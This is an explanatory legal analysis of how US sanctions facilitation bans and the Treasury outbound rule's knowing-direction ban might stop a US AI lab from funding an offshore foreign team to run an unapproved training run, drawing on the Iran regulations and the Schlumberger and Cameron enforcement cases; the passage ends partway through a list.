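# Facilitation and knowing-direction bans as a check on offshore AI training by foreign staff

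## Why can foreign staff defeat a rule that binds US persons?

Facilitation bans and knowing-direction bans are clauses in US law that stop Americans from helping or ordering foreigners to do what Americans may not do themselves. Facilitation bans are part of the economic sanctions that the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers. The knowing-direction ban is newer and narrower. It is in the Treasury's rule on US investment in sensitive technology in countries of concern (the outbound rule), which took effect on 2 January 2025. Congress put the outbound programme into statute in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act). Both bans exist because a company under a rule that applies only to Americans can hand the forbidden work to people the rule does not cover.

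That gap would open in AI policy if the United States ever required developers to get approval before a large training run, the computation that produces an AI model. A US lab could fund an all-foreign team abroad to do the run. Clauses borrowed from sanctions and investment law might fully or partly prevent this. US law currently has no such approval requirement, so any test of the clauses against training runs has to assume a hypothetical one.

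### Place, goods and persons

A government can attach a rule to the place where something happens, to the goods involved or to the people who act. US trade controls often use all three at once. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012) ban the supply of goods, technology or services to Iran "from the United States", which is a rule about place, and in the same sentence ban supply by a US person "wherever located", which is a rule about persons. The next section attaches a rule to goods. It bars a foreign company in a third country from knowingly re-exporting certain US items to Iran, even if the company has no other tie to the United States. This ban no longer applies once someone has substantially transformed the items into a foreign-made product, or where they make up less than 10 percent of such a product's value.

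Each ground has a weakness when the activity is a training run. A rule about runs on US soil doesn't cover runs abroad, and runs are easy to move because the operators and the chips need not be in the same country. An engineer in San Francisco can start a job on a cluster in Norway, and lawmakers would have to decide where that run takes place. A rule about goods would cover US chips abroad but not a cluster built from other chips. A person-based rule applies because of who acts, so a US company that may not conduct a run can't avoid the rule by renting a data centre in Norway. It would have to find someone else to conduct the run, and how easy that is depends on how the law defines "US person".

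### Who counts as a US person

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) defines a US person in section 850.229 of title 31 as any US citizen, any lawful permanent resident (green-card holder), any entity organised under US law, including its foreign branches, "or any person in the United States". The Code of Federal Regulations' *U.S. person* (2024) entry still had this wording in February 2026. Sanctions law uses almost the same definition, as in the Code of Federal Regulations' *United States person; U.S. person*, from the Ukraine-related sanctions on Russia.

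Under the last few words of the definition, US-person status can depend on location, so someone with no lasting tie to the United States is a US person only while in the country.

| Who and where | US person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in Vancouver | Yes | Citizenship |
| Indian citizen with a green card, in Vancouver | Yes | Permanent residence |
| Indian citizen on a temporary work visa, in California | Yes | Presence |
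| The same visa holder after a move to Vancouver | No | No remaining tie |
| Canadian engineer at a week of meetings in San Francisco | Yes, for that week | Presence |
| Vancouver branch of a US company | Yes | Part of a US entity |
| Canadian-incorporated subsidiary of a US company | No | Organised under Canadian law |

The rule can bind only one of two colleagues who have the same passport and move to Vancouver to do the same job, because a green card holder is a US person and a visa holder is not. Discussions of foreign staff often confuse "foreign national" with "non-US person", although some foreign nationals are US persons.

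Moving the visa holder is not enough by itself, though. If she stays on the US lab's payroll and starts the run as its employee, the lab has conducted the run through her, and the lab is a US person wherever its staff sit. The work leaves the rule's reach only when neither the people nor the entity they act for is a US person. That is why the offshore route needs a foreign company as well as foreign staff. (The outbound rule puts separate duties on a US parent for what its controlled foreign entities do, so a subsidiary is a riskier vehicle than an independent firm.)

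Congress could define "US person" differently. The definition in 15 USC 8101 includes a foreign subsidiary if a US firm controls it in fact, but excludes individuals who live abroad and work for foreign employers. It would cover the subsidiary in the last row of the table but not an American who took a job with an independent Canadian firm.

### How many researchers could step outside the line

The most recent large count of AI researchers is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published on 23 September 2026. They sampled more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a major machine learning venue, and found that 34 percent worked in the United States and 41 percent in China. *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상*, a report on the study in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, puts the US group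 at 3,514 people, of whom 2,300 (65 percent) took their first degree outside the United States. About 1,250, more than a third of the US group, were graduates of Chinese universities.

The share of researchers who could leave the US and be free of a person-based rule could be higher or lower than 65 percent, because the Carnegie Endowment study defines origin by the country of the first degree. A researcher with a Beijing degree may have been a US citizen for ten years, while a Canadian who went to college in Boston counts as American talent but would stop being a US person after leaving the country. The sample also mixes university and company staff, and the most secretive labs publish the least.

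Evidence from inside the labs is more limited. The first 11 researchers Meta named to its superintelligence lab in June 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. The Economist found that 15 percent of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, though the list included marketing and design staff as well as researchers. Neither figure shows anyone's immigration status.

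Broader measures vary widely with the definition. Lawfare reports that around 70 percent of college-educated tech workers in Silicon Valley were born abroad, while the Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that holders of the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, make up 4.3 percent of the national AI workforce. These figures are compatible because they cover different populations and the H-1B is only one of several visas. But none of these counts separates green-card holders from people on temporary visas, and the definition of a US person depends on that distinction. Published figures therefore don't show what share of researchers at US labs would cease to be US persons if they moved abroad. The share is probably large enough to staff a team, which may need only a few dozen of the right people.

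An offshore company does not need to recruit from US labs. About two-thirds of the NeurIPS sample already worked outside the United States, and few of those are likely to be Americans, since only 155 people with a US first degree had left the country. Experience with the largest models is also less concentrated in the United States than it was. The Carnegie Endowment noted in an earlier analysis (2025) that someone who wanted to work at the frontier had few options in China five or ten years ago, but that Chinese companies and universities now train frontier models.

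### The counterfactual test

Sanctions law and the outbound rule deal with substitution by putting a second duty on the US person behind the foreign person's transaction. Under a counterfactual test, the duty applies if the main ban would cover the same transaction carried out by a US person. In that case, a US person may not facilitate the transaction (under sanctions law) or knowingly direct it (under the outbound rule). These provisions put no duty on the foreign person.

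The sanctions and outbound rules word the test differently, which could matter for training runs. In the Iran part of the Code of Federal Regulations, the test is whether the act would be unlawful "if performed by a United States person or within the United States". The U.S. Department of the Treasury used only the first half in the outbound rule. If Congress banned large runs only on US soil, the outbound wording would not cover a run in Vancouver, because an American could lawfully do the same run there. The sanctions wording would cover it, because nobody could lawfully do the run in Nevada. Only a drafter who copied the shorter wording would therefore need a primary ban that also applies to US persons abroad.

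Under either wording, a secondary clause covers only conduct that a primary ban forbids. If Americans may do something themselves, these clauses don't stop them from helping foreigners do it. The outbound rule shows how far present law is from reaching a training run in this way, because it sets thresholds in training computation but applies them only to investments. It prohibits certain US investments in a company from a country of concern that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations (10^24 if the data are mainly biological sequences), and it requires notice to the Treasury for some investments when the system exceeds 10^23. A US lab that trains its own model with ten times the 10^25 threshold does not breach the rule, so a foreign company's run of the same size passes the counterfactual test, and US persons who facilitate or direct it are not assisting prohibited conduct.

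### No approval before training, so far

A suitable primary duty would require approval before a training run starts. To follow US persons around the world, that duty would have to come from federal law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026. An executive order of June 2026 set up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes that process as voluntary.

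The closest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and review processes in place. Accounts differ on what happens after the pause. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), developers would need approval before deploying a system. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a permit requirement for working on advanced AI at all, with prison terms of up to 20 years for the worst offenders. ExecutiveGov reports that for development outside the United States, the bill would steer policy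 toward international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The bill would also punish people who circumvent its restrictions, but that might or might not cover an American who helps a foreign team.

As of 11 November this was still only a bill, and to pass before December it would have needed the support of a Republican Congress and a president who had resisted calls for more oversight. Democrats had by then won a majority in the next Congress, but sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill there in January 2027. Almost certainly, then, no federal law in force by December 2026 required approval before training.

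Most of the rival proposals act at a later stage:

- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.
- Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI firms and a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.
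- Anthropic's own draft would let a federal judge suspend a model's release or use if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- An older Senate bill, which Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) tracks, would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Its latest recorded action is referral to committee in September 2025.

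Under the counterfactual test, a secondary clause covers only help with the stage that the primary ban covers. If the primary ban covers only deployment, an American could lawfully help a foreign team train the model. The federal government already has some power over finished models. The News International reports that export-control restrictions led Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and that access returned on 1 July. But those restrictions applied to models that had already been trained.

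### The worked case

Testing the clauses requires a hypothetical version of the missing duty, under which no US person may conduct a training run above 10^26 operations without an approved safety case. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe.

L is a US lab that wants a model from a training run of 2×10^26 operations and has no approved safety case. N is a Vancouver company organised under Canadian law, and all its staff are non-US persons. L does not own N, and Chinese citizens without green cards do not hold half of it. If they did, N could count as a person of a country of concern under the outbound rule, even though it is in Canada, and L could break existing law just by buying shares in it.

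The hypothetical duty bars L from conducting the run anywhere, whether in Nevada or Norway, but N may conduct it because the duty does not apply to N. N's run still fails the counterfactual test, because a US person could not lawfully do the same thing, so a facilitation or direction clause could bar L from helping with the run or directing it. If N obtained its own approved safety case, the run would pass the test and L could help openly. For that to happen, the drafters would have to provide for a regulator willing to accept applications from foreign companies.

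The run is expensive, and the size of the bill can be worked out from two assumptions. Suppose that each accelerator (the type of chip on which developers train models) does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, and that an hour on one costs $2. Then

2×10^26 ÷ 4×10^14 = 5×10^11 accelerator-seconds,

or about 139 million accelerator-hours, which at $2 each comes to about $280 million. On 100,000 accelerators the run would take 58 days. Both assumptions are rough. Chips twice as fast at the same hourly price would halve the bill, and a rent of $4 an hour would double it. The figure also leaves out salaries, data, failed attempts and the smaller experiments that come before a big run. A new company of a few dozen researchers is unlikely to have that much money of its own, and if L provides it, a US person has financed the run.

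## What does the sanctions ban on facilitation forbid?

If US law treated large training runs as it treats trade with Iran, L's $280 million would be enough to put it in breach. Section 560.208 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations forbids any US person, "wherever located", to approve, finance, facilitate or guarantee a foreign person's transaction that fails the counterfactual test. The section is one sentence long and defines none of these four verbs, so lawyers infer their meaning from other parts of the Iran regulations and from what OFAC has written about similar bans.

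### The four verbs

A US person *approves* a transaction by giving permission that the foreign person needs to go ahead. Suppose a German subsidiary can't sell pumps to an Iranian refinery until someone in Houston signs off on the contract. The person who signs has approved the sale, even though the pumps, the seller and the buyer are all outside the United States. A US person probably doesn't have to own the foreign company to approve its transaction. For example, a US lender with a contractual veto over a borrower's large deals could approve one by waiving the veto.

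*Financing* includes lending. In one example from the Iran regulations, a US person breaks the law by extending credit to a firm in a third country specifically so that the firm can make goods for sale to Iran. OFAC gives this as an example of exporting services to Iran, a separate offence, so a single loan can breach two bans. Transfers within a corporate group can also count as financing. OFAC's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 12959 With Respect to Iran* (1995) states that US banks could not transfer funds to their own foreign subsidiaries for deals the banks could not do themselves.

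To *guarantee* a transaction is to promise to meet someone else's obligation if they don't. A Turkish contractor might get a bank loan for a job in Iran only because a US company has promised to repay it if the contractor defaults. A ban on financing alone might not cover that promise, because the US company may never spend any money. In the worked case, a Canadian bank could lend N the price of the run because L guaranteed the loan, and L's accounts would show no payment to N.

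*Facilitating* is the catch-all term and covers, for instance, brokering. An American may not arrange a loan from a French bank to a firm that needs the money to supply Iran, even if the American neither lends nor guarantees anything. OFAC interpreted facilitation more broadly under a similar ban on trade with Sudan, which it has since repealed. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facilitation by a United States person* (2017) defined it as any unlicensed action by a US person that "assists or supports trading activity with Sudan by any person".

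The Sudan ban used the single term "facilitation", with brokering as an example, where the Iran clause lists four verbs. OFAC still read the Sudan ban to cover financing and insurance, so the other three verbs in the Iran clause may clarify the ban more than they widen it. A drafter could not narrow such a ban just by deleting "finance" and keeping "facilitate".

### Liability without knowledge or fault

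Section 560.208 does not require the US person to know that the transaction fails the counterfactual test. The omission looks deliberate, because several neighbouring sections do require knowledge. An American who sells goods to a buyer in a third country breaks the export ban if he knows, or has reason to know, that the goods are meant for Iran. The ban on re-exports by foreign companies has the same condition.

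Without such a condition, strict liability applies, as is the default in sanctions law. OFAC can bring an enforcement action without proving fault or intent (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2024, *Sanctions*). Accordingly, the definition of an apparent violation in OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* covers conduct and does not mention state of mind. Suppose a US insurer covers a Greek ship for a voyage to Oman, but the ship takes its cargo to Iran to fill an Iranian order. The insurer could owe a civil penalty even if it honestly believed the papers.

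Even under strict liability, OFAC must show that the US person helped the particular transaction. In the regulations' example about credit, the loan was made "specifically" to enable the Iranian business. A US bank that makes a general-purpose loan to a trading company has not obviously financed every sale the company later makes. OFAC does not have to prove what the bank knew, but it may have to prove what the loan was for, and the same emails will often be evidence of both.

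Fault also affects the penalty. OFAC classed the Dutch bank ING's violations as egregious in 2012 partly because it found that the bank had acted wilfully and recklessly, according to ACC Docket's *The OFAC/Export Control Evasion and Facilitation Prohibitions*, a December 2015 article for in-house lawyers.

Criminal liability can bring a prison sentence, but the government must also prove that the violation was wilful, which usually means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The insurer in the example would therefore not be criminally liable, though an executive who read a lawyer's warning and then financed the deal through a friend's company might be.

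A facilitation ban covers help that the ordinary law on aiding and abetting does not, because aiding and abetting requires someone to have committed an offence. A foreign firm that the sanctions don't bind commits none, so its American helper has not aided one. Another part of the same statute, which ACC Docket quotes, is closer to what a drafter would want. It punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be an offence if he did it himself. This provision applies to federal crimes in general, so if the hypothetical duty on training runs carried criminal penalties, prosecutors might be able to use it against L without any new clause. But they would have to show that L wilfully *caused* N's run. Helping with a run that N had already decided on would probably not be enough, though it would be under a facilitation ban.

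### Changing the approval rules and passing on the business

A company that can't approve a deal may try to avoid being asked to. Section 560.417 treats two ways of doing this as facilitation, but its list is not exhaustive, since OFAC introduces it with the words "among other instances".

A US person may not change its own operating policies, or those of a foreign affiliate, so that the affiliate can take on a specific Iranian contract without the US person's approval, if that approval was previously needed. It also may not change a particular affiliate's policies with the specific purpose of facilitating forbidden transactions.

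Suppose a Houston company must approve any contract above $5 million that its Dubai affiliate signs, and the affiliate finds an Iranian customer for a $20 million contract. The company raises the limit to $25 million in March, and the affiliate signs in April without approval from any American. Under section 560.417, the violation is raising the limit in March. If section 560.208 covered only approval of the contract itself, any company could escape the ban by giving up its right to approve.

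The rule about specific contracts applies only where the affiliate needed US approval before. If the Dubai affiliate had always signed its own contracts, Houston would have had nothing to alter. OFAC would then have to show that Houston had changed some other policy for the specific purpose of helping, or rely on section 560.203, which bans transactions meant to evade the sanctions. A company that adopts a recusal policy in the week of the deal may commit facilitation by adopting it.

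An AI lab could relax its safety approvals in the same way. Suppose L has a London subsidiary, and L's safety board in San Francisco must approve every run above 10^25 operations. Under a copy of section 560.417, L could not drop that requirement to let the London staff start a run that the hypothetical duty forbids L from doing. The copy would have less effect on N, because L doesn't own N. N is therefore probably not an affiliate, and L has no approval rule over N that it could relax.

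The ban also covers referrals, even to a foreign person who is not an affiliate. Americans may not refer to any foreign person "purchase orders, requests for bids, or similar business opportunities" involving Iran that they could not take up themselves. If an Iranian airline emails a parts dealer in Seattle, and the dealer forwards the email to a friend in Istanbul, the dealer has facilitated whatever sale follows, even if he takes no commission and never hears about the deal again.

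This rule would matter whenever a US company handed work to foreign staff outside its own group. If a customer asked L for a model that only an unapproved run could produce, L could not refer the customer to N. But the wording suits a trading company better than a laboratory, because L would use N mainly for a project of its own, which involves no purchase order from a customer. A regulator might argue that a research plan or a reservation on a large cluster is a "similar business opportunity". A drafter could avoid the argument by naming those things in the clause.

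### Where facilitation begins

Not all assistance counts as facilitation. OFAC stated the lower limit most clearly in its Sudan interpretation, since repealed. Under it, activity "of a purely clerical or reporting nature" was not facilitation if it did not further trade or financial transactions with Sudan. An American could therefore lawfully report the results of a subsidiary's Sudan trade, but could not insure that trade or warrant the quality of the goods.

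The exemption had two conditions, so clerical work did not automatically qualify. An accountant in Dallas who includes a subsidiary's Sudan revenue in the group's annual accounts meets both. Sending the Sudanese buyer an invoice is also clerical work, but it helps complete the sale, so it probably falls outside the exemption. By the same reasoning, an American at L could read N's published results and report them to L's board, but she could not restart N's training job after a hardware failure, even if the task was routine for her.

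Alongside the exemption, OFAC required a US parent to ensure that its foreign subsidiaries acted independently of any US person in all their dealings with Sudan, or face liability. The listed examples covered most of what a head office does for a subsidiary: business and legal planning, decision-making, the design, ordering and transport of goods, and financial and insurance risk.

OFAC removed the Sudan regulations from the Code in 2018, but lawyers still use their interpretation of facilitation. *Facilitation by a United States person*, from the sanctions research service TURBOFAC, describes it as still one of OFAC's most detailed explanations of the term. It also repeats a report that OFAC's chief counsel regarded the interpretation as the agency's view across all its programmes, and says OFAC's later answers to questions about Iran largely confirm this. This is decent evidence of OFAC's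 view, but it gives a company less protection than a regulation in force because the repealed text is no longer binding.

The clauses also differ in which transactions they cover. According to TURBOFAC, every embargo under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main US sanctions statute, had an explicit facilitation ban in April 2024, though some were narrower than others. The Iran clause covers a foreign person's transaction if *any* ban in the Iran regulations would apply to an American who did the same. The Russia-related clause, section 589.215 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Prohibited facilitation*, 2022), uses the same four verbs and also has no knowledge requirement, but it covers a foreign person's transaction only if one of three sections of the Russia-related rules would forbid an American to do the same. An American who helps with a transaction that only another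 section would forbid does not breach this clause, but may breach another rule.

If Congress required approval both for training runs and for releasing models, a clause that followed the Russian pattern might cover only the requirement for training runs, so L could still help N release a model. A clause that followed the Iranian pattern would cover both requirements and any that Congress added later.

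### From the Conoco deal to a general ban

The facilitation ban on Iran began as a response to a deal that an American company made through a foreign affiliate. In March 1995 the Texas oil company Conoco announced a contract, reportedly worth about $1 billion, to develop two oil fields off Iran's Sirri Island. Conoco argued that it did not need US government approval because the deal involved only a Dutch affiliate, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Conoco Defends Deal to Develop Two Fields in Iran* (1995).

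On 15 March, President Clinton (1995) blocked that route in *Executive Order 12957*. He barred US persons from contracts to manage or finance the development of Iranian oil, and from approving such contracts by entities they owned or controlled. The order does not use the word "facilitation", but the ban on approval was enough in Conoco's case, since an affiliate is unlikely to sign a billion-dollar contract without its parent's consent. Mulva, writing for Conoco's successor ConocoPhillips, later said in *Response to Written Questions Submitted by Hon. Frank R. Lautenberg* that the sanctions had precluded its involvement. Iran still found a company to develop the Sirri fields, as the French company Total agreed in July 1995 to take Conoco's place.

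Clinton's *Executive Order 12959* (1995) was the first of the Iran orders with the facilitation wording. Issued on 6 May 1995, seven weeks after the ban on oil contracts, it extended the embargo to most trade and investment and banned "approval or facilitation" by US persons. The facilitation ban still applied only to the transactions of entities that a US person owned or controlled. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions Regulations; Implementation of Executive Orders 12957 and 12959* (1995) included the same limit in the first version of section 560.208 that September. The clause would not have covered an independent company like N.

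OFAC seems to have expected companies to respond by loosening their control of subsidiaries. On 19 May 1995, less than two weeks after the second order, it told US persons not to change their policies or procedures to let a controlled foreign entity do what they could not do themselves.

Clinton extended the ban to independent foreign companies in 1997, first for Burma and then for Iran. In May he prohibited new US investment in Burma and any "approval or other facilitation" of such investment by a foreign person, according to his report to Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 105-175*). *Executive Order 13059* (Clinton, 1997), issued on 19 August, did the same for Iran in more detail. It dropped the condition of ownership or control, named financing and guarantees alongside approval and facilitation, and added the counterfactual test in its present form. OFAC's *Iranian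 Transactions Regulations* (1999) put that order into the Code, and the current wording of sections 560.208 and 560.417 dates from then.

Even under the wider clause, controlled subsidiaries could trade with Iran as long as no American helped. Congress closed that gap in 2012, and section 560.215 now bans foreign entities that a US person owns or controls from knowingly dealing with Iran. A US person meets that test by holding at least half the equity or a majority of board seats, or by otherwise controlling the entity's actions, policies or personnel decisions. If the entity breaks the ban, its US owner is liable for the civil penalty. For an independent foreign company, the facilitation clause is still the main restraint on American help. L does not own N, so a drafter who copied only the 2012 rule would cover N only if L controlled it in fact.

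### Is "facilitate" too vague?

US courts can refuse to enforce a law so vague that people can't tell what it forbids, and "facilitate" is an obvious word to challenge on those grounds. Practitioners call the word's reach enormous. Mondaq's *US Agencies Caution Foreign-Based Persons on Extraterritorial Reach of US Sanctions* gives a range from passive IT services to active involvement. ACC Docket warned company lawyers that even seemingly harmless legal advice could be a problem if it facilitated a deal with a sanctioned party.

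The uncertainty is greatest for parent companies. *Triggering Parent Company Liability Under United States Sanctions Regimes* (Lau, 2004) uses the example of Halliburton, a Texas oil-services company. Its Cayman Islands subsidiary, which had its headquarters in Dubai, earned all its revenue from Iran, nearly $40 million in 2003. At that time the law let such a subsidiary trade with Iran as long as US persons stayed out of it. But a parent company normally sets budgets, appoints directors and runs the group's computer systems. If head office approves one annual budget for the whole group and the Dubai office spends its share on drilling tools for Iran, nobody in Texas has approved an Iranian contract, but money from the Texas budget has plainly supported one. It is unclear from the four verbs whether that is facilitation.

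Strict liability makes the unclear wording a bigger problem, because under the civil rules an employer can be liable for what an employee did even if the employee had no idea that a forbidden deal existed. Such an employee has much more reason to complain about the wording than someone who knows she is helping with a forbidden deal.

Defenders of the ban can answer that OFAC helps people interpret "facilitate". It publishes examples and answers to common questions, and it issues general licences for whole classes of transactions and specific licences for individual applicants' plans. Companies can also write to the agency before they act. In February 2006 a Maryland company, Afripayments, asked for a licence to run a money-transfer service from the United States to Sudan. OFAC's reply letter, *Case No. SU-1788*, set out the export and facilitation bans.

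This works well for a company with lawyers, a defined plan and time to wait, but less well for an engineer who has to decide this afternoon whether to answer a foreign colleague's message. Informal contact with the government doesn't guarantee safety either. Conoco regularly briefed US officials on its talks with Iran, and by its own account in Oil & Gas Journal's *Conoco* (1995), the administration objected only at the last minute.

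The reply also depends on guidance that took decades to develop. The first general clause on training runs would have no such guidance, and a lab's lawyers would probably tell American staff to avoid all contact with foreign teams, including contact that made a run safer. An American who reviewed N's safety tests might be "supporting" N's run in the broad sense that OFAC gave the word for Sudan. To avoid that result, the drafters could include an exemption for clerical work and reporting in the first version, give examples from AI development, and let the regulator license safety work. They could also require knowledge for a breach, which would remove much of the unfairness but make breaches harder to prove.

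## How has the facilitation ban been enforced when foreign staff did the work?

In April 2015, a federal judge in Washington ordered Schlumberger Oilfield Holdings to pay $232.7 million. Its foreign subsidiaries had served customers in Iran and Sudan for years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Court Issues Written Judgment Accepting Guilty Plea of Schlumberger Oilfield Holdings* describes the case as the first conviction of a company for facilitation under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

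Schlumberger Oilfield Holdings is a British Virgin Islands company and its parent, Schlumberger Ltd., is a Curaçao company, so neither was a US person. In *Schlumberger Oilfield Holdings Ltd. Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $232 Million*, a law firm's memorandum to clients, Weinstein, Meyer and colleagues (2015) report that the government acknowledged this. Both companies could therefore lawfully work in oilfields in Iran and Sudan as long as they used no US persons, goods or services.

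But the group ran part of the business from Sugar Land, Texas, where its Drilling & Measurements unit (D&M) was headquartered. D&M was part of the Curaçao parent, and many of its staff in Texas were not US citizens. The law firm Steptoe explains in its analysis of the plea papers that the unit and these employees were still US persons because they were in the United States.

### Spending, decisions and technical help from Texas

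According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Schlumberger Oilfield Holdings Ltd. Agrees to Plead Guilty*, D&M's staff in the United States broke the sanctions between early 2004 and June 2010 when they approved spending for Iran and Sudan, made business decisions about the two countries, and helped to repair equipment there. In the worked case, L might do the same for N by funding it, directing it and supplying it with know-how.

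Oilfield staff around the world used a forecasting system to request new tools and large purchases, and D&M's Global Asset Manager in the United States had to approve every request. D&M made its equipment in Britain and France as well as the United States, so some of the tools may never have been on US soil, but the manager's approval was enough for a breach.

Staff abroad knew this was a problem and disguised the orders. In emails to the United States they called Iran "Northern Gulf" and Sudan "Southern Egypt" or "South Egypt". In the ordering system they replaced the codes for the two countries with "BGM", the code for a bonded warehouse in the United Arab Emirates. Steptoe quotes the reason they gave to colleagues in Iran: "since US/European people cannot approve [Iran] orders".

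The false codes could have helped the defence as well as the prosecution. The crime requires wilfulness, and if foreign staff were deceiving the manager, the manager did not knowingly approve anything for Iran. But in other emails, people abroad openly discussed the Iranian and Sudanese business, and the steps they were taking to conceal it, with colleagues in the United States. The government maintained that D&M's management knew US sanctions applied and encouraged the concealment anyway.

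Managers in Texas also treated the two countries as part of a worldwide business. They compared expected revenue in Iran with revenue elsewhere, joined conference calls about results in every market, and once singled out Iran as needing more attention because its results were disappointing. These are routine head-office activities that don't require anyone to sign an Iranian contract. Steptoe concludes that a company has to discuss sanctioned countries in separate meetings, without any US person. By that standard, a quarterly review at L that covered N's run along with L's own projects would be risky even if nobody at L gave an order.

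Some technical help reached Iran and Sudan almost automatically. When a drilling tool failed, field staff described the fault in a computer system, which generally sent the query to a suitable expert. The hardest queries ordinarily went to the centre that had made the tool, so staff in the United States received and answered some questions from Iran and Sudan. An AI lab could easily make the same mistake. If L and N shared a chat channel for failed training jobs, an engineer at L might answer a question from Vancouver without thinking about who had asked it.

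D&M staff also got around Schlumberger's own export policy, which allowed US-made equipment to go to a sanctioned country only if it had been outside the United States for more than a year. They arranged to ship new equipment from the United States to a third country that already had an identical older item. The new item stayed there and the older one went to the sanctioned country. Weinstein and colleagues report that the swaps did not violate the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exported goods. The Justice Department still found a sanctions violation, because the swaps facilitated the supply of US-made equipment to Iran and Sudan.

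The same trick would work with chips. L could send new accelerators to a data centre in Norway so that the centre could release its older ones to N. A rule about goods might allow this if the older chips could be transferred freely. A facilitation clause would probably cover it if investigators could show why L sent the new ones.

The charging documents were not limited to US-made equipment. Steptoe reads them as covering US managers who tried to speed up foreign colleagues' shipments of non-US goods. Applied to training runs, that reading would cover an American at L who phoned a Norwegian data centre to get N an earlier start date, even if the data centre had no American chips.

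### Why the recusal policy failed

Schlumberger's policy required US persons to recuse themselves from any business related to Iran or Sudan, which should have prevented most of this. In announcing the plea, the Justice Department criticised the company for poor training and weak enforcement of its policies in general, but did not mention recusal. According to both law firms' accounts of the court papers, the company failed to instruct D&M's staff to recuse themselves.

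According to Steptoe, many of the non-citizens in D&M's US offices had "little or no prior exposure to US sanctions laws". A French engineer who had lawfully advised on an Iranian well from Paris would have had no reason to think that giving the same advice from Texas was illegal unless someone told her.

Training would not have fixed the spending system, though, which made no exception for sanctioned countries. If the Global Asset Manager had stepped aside, nobody else could have approved the Iranian requests. Under section 560.417, the company also could not safely have moved those approvals abroad once the orders were coming in. Recusal works only if foreign staff have the authority to decide before a forbidden deal arises.

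A later case shows that staff can break the rule even after training. In 2021 OFAC settled with Schlumberger Rod Lift, a former subsidiary of the group, as the legal news site JD Supra reported. The case concerned US persons' facilitation of transactions with Sudan. According to GW Thompson Law, the employees had received sanctions training that covered facilitation and knew that company policy ruled out business with Sudan. OFAC did not explain whether they had ignored the instructions or misunderstood them. It cited only the US company, not the foreign affiliates.

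### How prosecutors reached a foreign company

In the 2015 case, by contrast, the defendant was a foreign company, Schlumberger Oilfield Holdings. Prosecutors charged it with one count of conspiring with D&M's staff in the United States to export services to Iran and Sudan, facilitate trade with those countries and evade the sanctions. They did not accuse the company of itself providing any services from the United States. They also did not charge the parent, although D&M was one of the parent's units. Steptoe thinks this raises questions about how the government chose its defendant.

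A foreign company that agrees with Americans to break a facilitation ban may be guilty of conspiracy even though the ban itself does not bind it. If the hypothetical duty on training runs came with a facilitation clause and criminal penalties, N could lawfully conduct the run with its own money but might commit a US crime by agreeing that L would pay. Prosecutors would then have to bring N to court. Schlumberger had good reasons to plead guilty because it had offices in Texas and a large business to protect, but a Vancouver company with no American assets or customers would have fewer.

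The $232,708,356 penalty combined a forfeiture of $77,569,452, the proceeds of the illegal acts, with a fine of twice that amount. The fine was then the largest criminal fine in any prosecution under the Act. The company also accepted three years of probation. For the same period, its parent agreed to stay out of Iran and Sudan, report on its compliance with sanctions and hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

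The financial penalty came years after the illegal conduct began in 2004. The investigation began in 2009 and the guilty plea followed in 2015. The business in Iran lasted long enough to be investigated while it was still running, but L's run might be over in two months. The prospect of a similar penalty might still deter L from funding the run, but the penalty would come too late to stop a run that had started.

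### Four managers and five contracts at Cameron

A US manager can break sanctions law just by approving a contract. OFAC (2021) settled with Cameron International, a Houston supplier to the oil and gas industry, over such approvals. Cameron's Romanian subsidiary sold equipment for an oil platform in the Russian Arctic to Gazprom-Neft Shelf, a Russian company subject to US sanctions on such projects. Cameron's rules required certain US persons to approve contracts that exceeded set values or departed from its standard terms.

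The Romanian staff emailed Houston for approval, and between July 2015 and November 2016 four managers approved five contracts. The managers, all US persons, were a division president, two vice presidents of finance and a senior manager. For one contract, they also approved forms that let the Romanian staff start work before the final signature. The subsidiary eventually made 111 shipments to the Russian company.

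Cameron's staff filled in a form at each stage of a Russian deal, from quotation to delivery, so that the compliance office could check for exports of goods and for Americans working in the field. The form included no warning that a US manager's part in a subsidiary's deal could also be illegal.

Cameron paid $1,423,766, about 6 percent of the legal maximum of $22.4 million, because OFAC judged the case not to be egregious. OFAC still counted three aggravating factors:

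- The managers knew that they were approving supplies for Arctic oil production or exploration in Russia.
- The sales gave a real economic benefit to a company under sanctions and worked directly against US foreign policy.
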